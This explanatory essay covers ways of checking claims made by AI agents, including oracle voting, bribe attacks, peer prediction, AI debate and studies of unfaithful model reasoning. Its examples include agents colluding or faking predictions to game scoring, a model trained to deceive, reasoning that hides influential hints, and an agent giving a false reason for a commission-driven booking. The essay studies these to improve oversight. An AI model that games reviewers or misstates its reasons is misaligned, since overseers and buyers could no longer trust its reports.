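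The guarantee depends on the Airlock's software, the proof checker and the descriptions of what each tool does. If the booking tool can charge a fee that its description leaves out, the agent can prove that it is within budget and still overspend. The parties can either confirm which software is running by remote attestation, which again means trusting the chip maker, or choose a host they both trust.

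The hotel ratings come from an "expert", which in this example is a language model with a fixed prompt. Both parties agree in advance to treat its verdict as the truth, and the Airlock records the first rating so that the agent can't keep asking until it gets a better one. The proof for a booking shows that the expert rated the hotel at least 7, but not that the hotel deserved that rating.

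## Claims that cannot be recomputed or proved

No program could determine whether a hotel in the family's travel example was any good, and most of what people want to know from agents cannot be checked by a program either. For example, a buyer may ask whether a plan is safe, or why an agent preferred one supplier to another. Rerunning the agent repeats its claim without testing it, and outside mathematics and some software, people seldom have a definition precise enough for a formal proof. Researchers have tried to get reliable answers to such questions, mostly by paying for honesty or by setting rival experts against each other.

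### The oracle problem

A ledger's nodes can test an entry only if they already have everything the test needs. *SchellingCoin* (Buterin, 2014) uses the temperature in Berlin as an example. A node cannot calculate whether it is 11 or 17 degrees there. It needs a thermometer reading, and somebody has to decide which thermometers to trust.

Digital signatures don't remove the need for that decision. Some cameras now sign their photographs to show where they came from. Allen and colleagues point out that someone can use such a camera to photograph an AI-generated image on a good monitor. The photograph then has a valid signature even though the scene it shows never existed.

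The same limit applies to a statement on the ledger that a certain model examined some code and found it safe. The entry shows that someone with the seller's key made the statement by a certain time, but the seller could have typed the verdict by hand, and the code may be unsafe even if the verdict did come from the model. Allen and colleagues call the belief that such records make AI trustworthy a misconception (D.4), writing that blockchains "make transactions transparent, not reasoning".

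Recording a model's origins adds little, because even a true list of the training data doesn't determine how the model will behave. The training procedure matters too. Allen and colleagues add that nobody has a generally effective way to find a backdoor, even with full access to the weights.

The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a new British research centre with a £2.4 million public grant, wants to make ledgers reflect the physical world more reliably. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* describes a supplier's agent that claims a low carbon footprint and sound finances but can't show its confidential records to the buyer's agent. CCTI's research aim is to bind each record to its source and then prove facts about the records without revealing them. If this works, forging a meter reading will become much harder, but a factory with a second, unmetered furnace could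 still submit genuine readings that leave that furnace out.

### Paying voters to agree

Buterin proposed solving the Berlin problem by asking many people and paying those whose answers agree. This relies on a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. In his illustration, two prisoners in separate rooms go free if they pick the same number from a list that includes 14237, 59049, 100000 and 132156. Most people pick 100000, because it stands out and they expect the other prisoner to notice that too.

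Buterin argued that the truth stands out in the same way when the question is one of fact. In his protocol, each participant first submits a hash of their answer combined with their own address, so that nobody can copy it. They reveal their answers in the next block. Software then sorts the answers by size and pays everyone whose answer falls between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Police use a similar method when they question suspects separately, since the accounts of people who tell the truth will match without coordination.

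Suppose reviewers vote on whether a program is safe, and each reviewer who votes with the majority earns $1. The program is unsafe. The table shows what one reviewer earns.

| Reviewer's vote | Most others vote "unsafe" | Most others vote "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" (true) | $1 | $0 |
| "Safe" (false) | $0 | $1 |

Whether everyone votes "safe" or everyone votes "unsafe", no participant can gain by changing only their own vote. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, and the payments do not favour the true one.

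Voters may also converge on an answer that is easier to find than the true one. If nine programs in ten get the verdict "safe", an agent that always votes "safe" without opening a file earns 90 cents per vote on average. And because models often make the same mistakes, an agent rewarded for matching other models may earn the most by giving a typical model's answer, even when it can tell that answer is wrong.

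Buterin recognised that collusion could break the scheme. He thought a coalition with 49% of the votes would probably succeed and one with 1% would not, but he left open where the limit lay. Less than a year later, he described an attack that requires no votes.

### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

The attack, which Buterin credits to the computer scientist Andrew Miller, appears in Buterin (2015), *The P + epsilon Attack*. The attacker promises to pay everyone who votes "safe" slightly more than the normal reward, but only if "safe" loses. With a normal reward of $1 and a bribe of $1.01, the payments become:

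| Reviewer's vote | Most others vote "unsafe" | Most others vote "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" (true) | $1 | $0 |
| "Safe" (false) | $1.01 | $1 |

Voting "safe" now pays better whichever way most of the others vote. Even a reviewer who is certain that the attack will fail earns an extra cent by joining it. If all the reviewers vote "safe" for the higher payout, "safe" wins, the condition for the bribe isn't met, and the attacker pays nothing.

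The reviewers have to believe the promise, so the attacker can lock the money in a smart contract that pays out automatically. With nine reviewers, at most four can vote "safe" and still lose, so the attacker needs only $4.04, even if the verdict releases a $1 million payment.

Buterin considers several defences. Reviewers could put down deposits and lose them for voting with the minority, losing more when the vote is close. If a losing vote could cost a reviewer $100, the bribe would have to exceed $101, and the attacker in this example would need a little over $404. The attack would still cost nothing if it succeeded, but fewer people could afford to promise the bribes. Alternatively, the reviewers could agree that 51% of them will vote truthfully and 49% will collect the bribe. Each would then do better by joining the 49%, so the agreement would not last.

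The same bribe works against Bitcoin in theory. Miners earned 25 bitcoins per block in 2015, so an attacker could promise to pay 25.01 bitcoins, only if the attacker's branch lost, to anyone who mined on it. Buterin suggests that Bitcoin may have survived because enough miners are altruistic to make an attacker unsure of success. A successful bribe could only change which valid payments the ledger includes, because full nodes would still reject a forged signature. There is no such check on reviewers who vote on whether code is safe, so a successful bribe can determine their verdict.

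AI agents might resist the bribe better than Buterin's self-interested voters if their training makes them refuse to lie for a cent. But their owners would receive the money, and an owner could replace a model that refuses the bribe with one that accepts it.

### A disputed deal and a market for models

Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, uses a voting system called UMA to settle disputed bets. Anyone can propose a result by putting down a $750 bond. If somebody disputes it, holders of UMA's token vote in proportion to their holdings, and those who vote with the majority gain at the expense of those who don't.

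In March 2025, Polymarket users had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with President Trump before April. CoinDesk (2025) reports that the market's probability of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although the governments had announced no agreement. UMA's token holders voted to uphold "yes". Many users blamed a large holder, and one of the five largest, with about 1.3 million tokens, had voted that way. UMA's supporters denied that this was an attack and said the system had worked properly. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused to refund them, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

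Nobody has shown that a bribe was involved, and a large holder may sincerely have read the question differently. Still, this should have been an easy case, because newspapers were following the event closely and anyone could look up whether the two governments had signed. If the vote can go wrong on a question like that, it would probably do no better on whether a program contains a flaw that nobody has found yet.

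Bittensor uses stake-weighted voting to judge the answers of AI models. *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025) describes a main blockchain with separate subnets for tasks such as processing language or classifying images. On each subnet, "miners" run models and validators score their answers. The scores determine how much of Bittensor's currency, TAO, each miner receives. The blockchain records the scores and payments, while the models run outside it on ordinary computers.

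Bittensor combines the scores by finding the highest level that validators with at least half of the stake meet or exceed, then lowering any score above that level to match it. Suppose three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake and give a miner scores of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. Only the first validator, with 40% of the stake, gave at least 0.8, but the first two together hold 75% and both gave at least 0.3, so the consensus is 0.3. If the first validator held 55%, the consensus would be 0.8, regardless of the other two scores. Validators whose scores are above the consensus also tend to earn less, so this is another form of payment for agreement.

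The distribution of stake therefore matters a great deal. In *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), Elizabeth Lui and Jiahao Sun examined all 64 Bittensor subnets then active and found that stake and rewards were heavily concentrated, and that rewards depended much more on stake than on the quality of the work. Mafrur similarly concludes that many AI token projects reproduce the structure of centralised AI services, with token payments and votes added on top.

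### Rewarding useful reports instead of matching ones

Paying reviewers for agreeing with each other discourages them from reporting anything unusual. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed a method called peer prediction to correct this. It uses each reviewer's report to forecast what another reviewer will say, and pays the first reviewer according to how good the forecast is.

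Their numerical example, applied to code, starts with equal numbers of sound and flawed programs. Reviewers form a good impression of 85% of the sound programs and 45% of the flawed ones. Overall, then, 65% of impressions are good. A reviewer who gets a bad impression should put the chance that the program is sound at

0.5 · 0.15 / 0.35 ≈ 21%

The chance that the next reviewer will get a good impression is then 0.21 · 0.85 + 0.79 · 0.45, or about 54%. If only matching counted, the reviewer with the bad impression would report a good one.

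Peer prediction works out the forecast for the reviewer. A report of "bad" becomes a forecast that the next report will be "good" with a probability of 54%, while a report of "good" becomes a forecast of 71%. The reviewer's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what the next reviewer actually reports. For a reviewer with a bad impression, the expected scores are

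honest report: 0.54 · ln 0.54 + 0.46 · ln 0.46 ≈ −0.69

false report: 0.54 · ln 0.71 + 0.46 · ln 0.29 ≈ −0.75

A reviewer scores better by being honest than by lying if the next reviewer is honest too. The scores are negative, but the system can add a constant to make them positive. The reviewer doesn't need to do any mathematics, but must trust whoever runs the system to calculate the forecast properly.

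Dishonest equilibria remain, however. If every reviewer always reports "good" without looking, each one scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, while honest reviewers average about −0.63. Miller and colleagues suggest balancing the payments so that one reviewer's gain is another's loss and the group cannot profit. They also suggest choosing the comparison reviewer at random after the reports are in. If the reports look suspicious, they would have an outside expert evaluate the product, which makes the expert a trusted arbiter, though one who seldom has to act.

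The method also assumes that all the reviewers start with the same beliefs, that the system knows those beliefs, and that the reviewers' impressions are independent once the program's true quality is fixed. Models that share blind spots violate the last assumption. Suppose that tidy comments impress most models. An agent that finds a flaw in a program with tidy comments can then expect the next reviewer to report "good" with a higher probability than the system assumes, so it may earn more by not reporting the flaw. Miller and colleagues discuss a similar problem with "yes-men", who report what they think the boss will think. Agents can be unusually good at this kind of prediction, because they may be able to run the models they expect their peers to use.

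### Answers that are more popular than expected

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, also from 2004, works without information about what people believed beforehand. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method rewards accurate predictions and answers that are more common than people predicted.

Prelec and two colleagues later used the same idea to choose an answer instead of setting payments. Suppose 60% of people answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average they predict that 70% will. The method picks "no", the correct answer, because its 40% support exceeds the predicted 30%. This works because people who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others will get it wrong. MIT News reports that the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting in tests on human respondents.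 The questions included state capitals, skin diagnoses and art prices.

This could also help a correct minority of agents prevail, but not when every model has the same misconception. Agents can also manipulate the result by lying about their predictions. Suppose 70 of 100 agents vote "unsafe" and predict that 35% will vote "safe". The other 30 vote "safe" and claim to expect no "safe" votes. The average prediction falls to 24.5%, below the actual share of 30%, so "safe" wins as the surprisingly popular answer. The liars lose some of the payment for accurate predictions, but they may accept that loss.

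### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested peer prediction on language models. A small "expert" model estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without any help and then after reading another participant's answer. The second participant's score is the improvement:

log P(first answer | second answer) − log P(first answer)

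If reading the second answer raises the estimated probability of the first from 10% to 20%, the score is ln 2, about 0.69. The reasoning is that an agent who has solved a tricky problem can often predict where others will go wrong, while a misleading or empty answer is less useful for predicting other answers.

Peer prediction doesn't require the expert to know the right answer. When Qiu and colleagues asked models to judge answers directly, the judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction got better at detecting deception as the size gap widened, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times as large as the expert. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked using peer prediction. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert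 had only 135 million parameters.

These are the most encouraging results for any method that works without a competent judge. But the theory behind them covers only a participant who deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that collusion needs further research. They also prove that honesty remains approximately the best policy when participants start with different beliefs, provided the pool is large and its members' beliefs are representative. An open network can't easily ensure this, since one owner may supply most of the participants. The scores are also relative, so they can rank two security reviews but can't show that either is good enough to rely on.

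### Two rivals before a judge

Refereed learning extends dispute games to questions about the outside world. A buyer compares two models with the help of two rival experts and a single laboratory test. Canetti and colleagues designed it to work even when the models rarely disagree. If the models disagree on one input in a million, random testing would take about a million experiments to find one such input. The experts therefore help the buyer draw a fair sample from only the inputs where the models disagree, and the buyer's one test settles any conflict between the experts' reports, provided one expert is honest.

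When each prediction is simply right or wrong and all inputs are equally likely, the chosen model will, with high probability, make at most 1 + ε times as many errors as the better one. If ε is 0.1 and the better model is wrong 1% of the time, this limit is 1.1%. The buyer can make ε as small as it likes by taking a larger sample. However, Canetti and colleagues prove that any fully general protocol of this kind can require the experts to do an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the length of the inputs.

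Their method still depends on one trustworthy experiment. A buyer can synthesise a protein and see how it behaves, but no comparable experiment shows that a ten-year business plan is sound. For such questions, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems debate before a human judge. They hoped that pointing out a lie would be easier than defending one.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked two models that had read a story to argue for different answers to a question about it. A judge who hadn't read the story then chose between the answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Debate raised the accuracy of language-model judges from 48% to 76%.

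Debate helped these judges, but the debaters could support their arguments with quotations, and software confirmed which quotations appeared in the story. A debate about whether a plan is safe may have few facts that can be checked this way. A dishonest debater can also make an argument so long that the honest one knows it is wrong but can't find the mistake, so having an honest debater doesn't guarantee the right verdict.

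Both methods therefore still need an arbiter, although they give it less to do. In refereed learning, the arbiter only has to run one test. In a debate, it has to recognise the better argument, and somebody has to choose an arbiter who can. Two agents that don't trust each other may find it as hard to agree on an arbiter as on the original question.

### Why an agent did what it did

Conduct claims raise a different problem, because the evidence about an agent's reasons usually comes from the agent itself. Suppose the travel agency's agent books a hotel and explains that it chose the quietest one. A succinct proof can establish that the promised model produced both the booking and the explanation from a given input. But it doesn't show that the explanation is true, and it would be equally valid if the agent had chosen the hotel for the commission.

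*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic researchers in 2025, showed that a model's stated reason can be far from the real one. It traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as the model added 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had no apparent motive to deceive. It had learned how people explain addition from human text, and had learned how to add separately.

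Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), another Anthropic team inserted hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

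Both models are old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. Written reasoning is still useful, since it revealed the hint in a substantial minority of cases. But a buyer who accepts it as a full account of the agent's motives would often be wrong, and a proof of execution wouldn't reveal what the reasoning left out.

CCTI aims to let agents prove their reasoning without trusted third parties. One possible version is a proof that the stated steps lead logically to the conclusion. That would be a useful test of the argument, but an agent can give a valid argument for a decision it made on other grounds.

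The hint experiment suggests a more practical test. Someone with the model and its complete input can change one part of the input and run the model again. If the agency's agent picks a certain hotel in 80 of 100 runs when that hotel pays a commission, but in only 50 of 100 when it doesn't, the commission influenced the choice, whatever the agent wrote. Other people can repeat the runs or demand proofs of them, so this part of a conduct claim becomes a set of execution claims.

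However, the buyer has to think of the right change to test, and an agent might favour the hotel because of a phrase in an email that nobody thought to remove. The test can also miss both influences if the commission and a flattering review would each be enough to tip the choice, because removing either one alone makes no difference. The test requires access to the model and a record of everything it read, which the agency may have good reasons to keep private.
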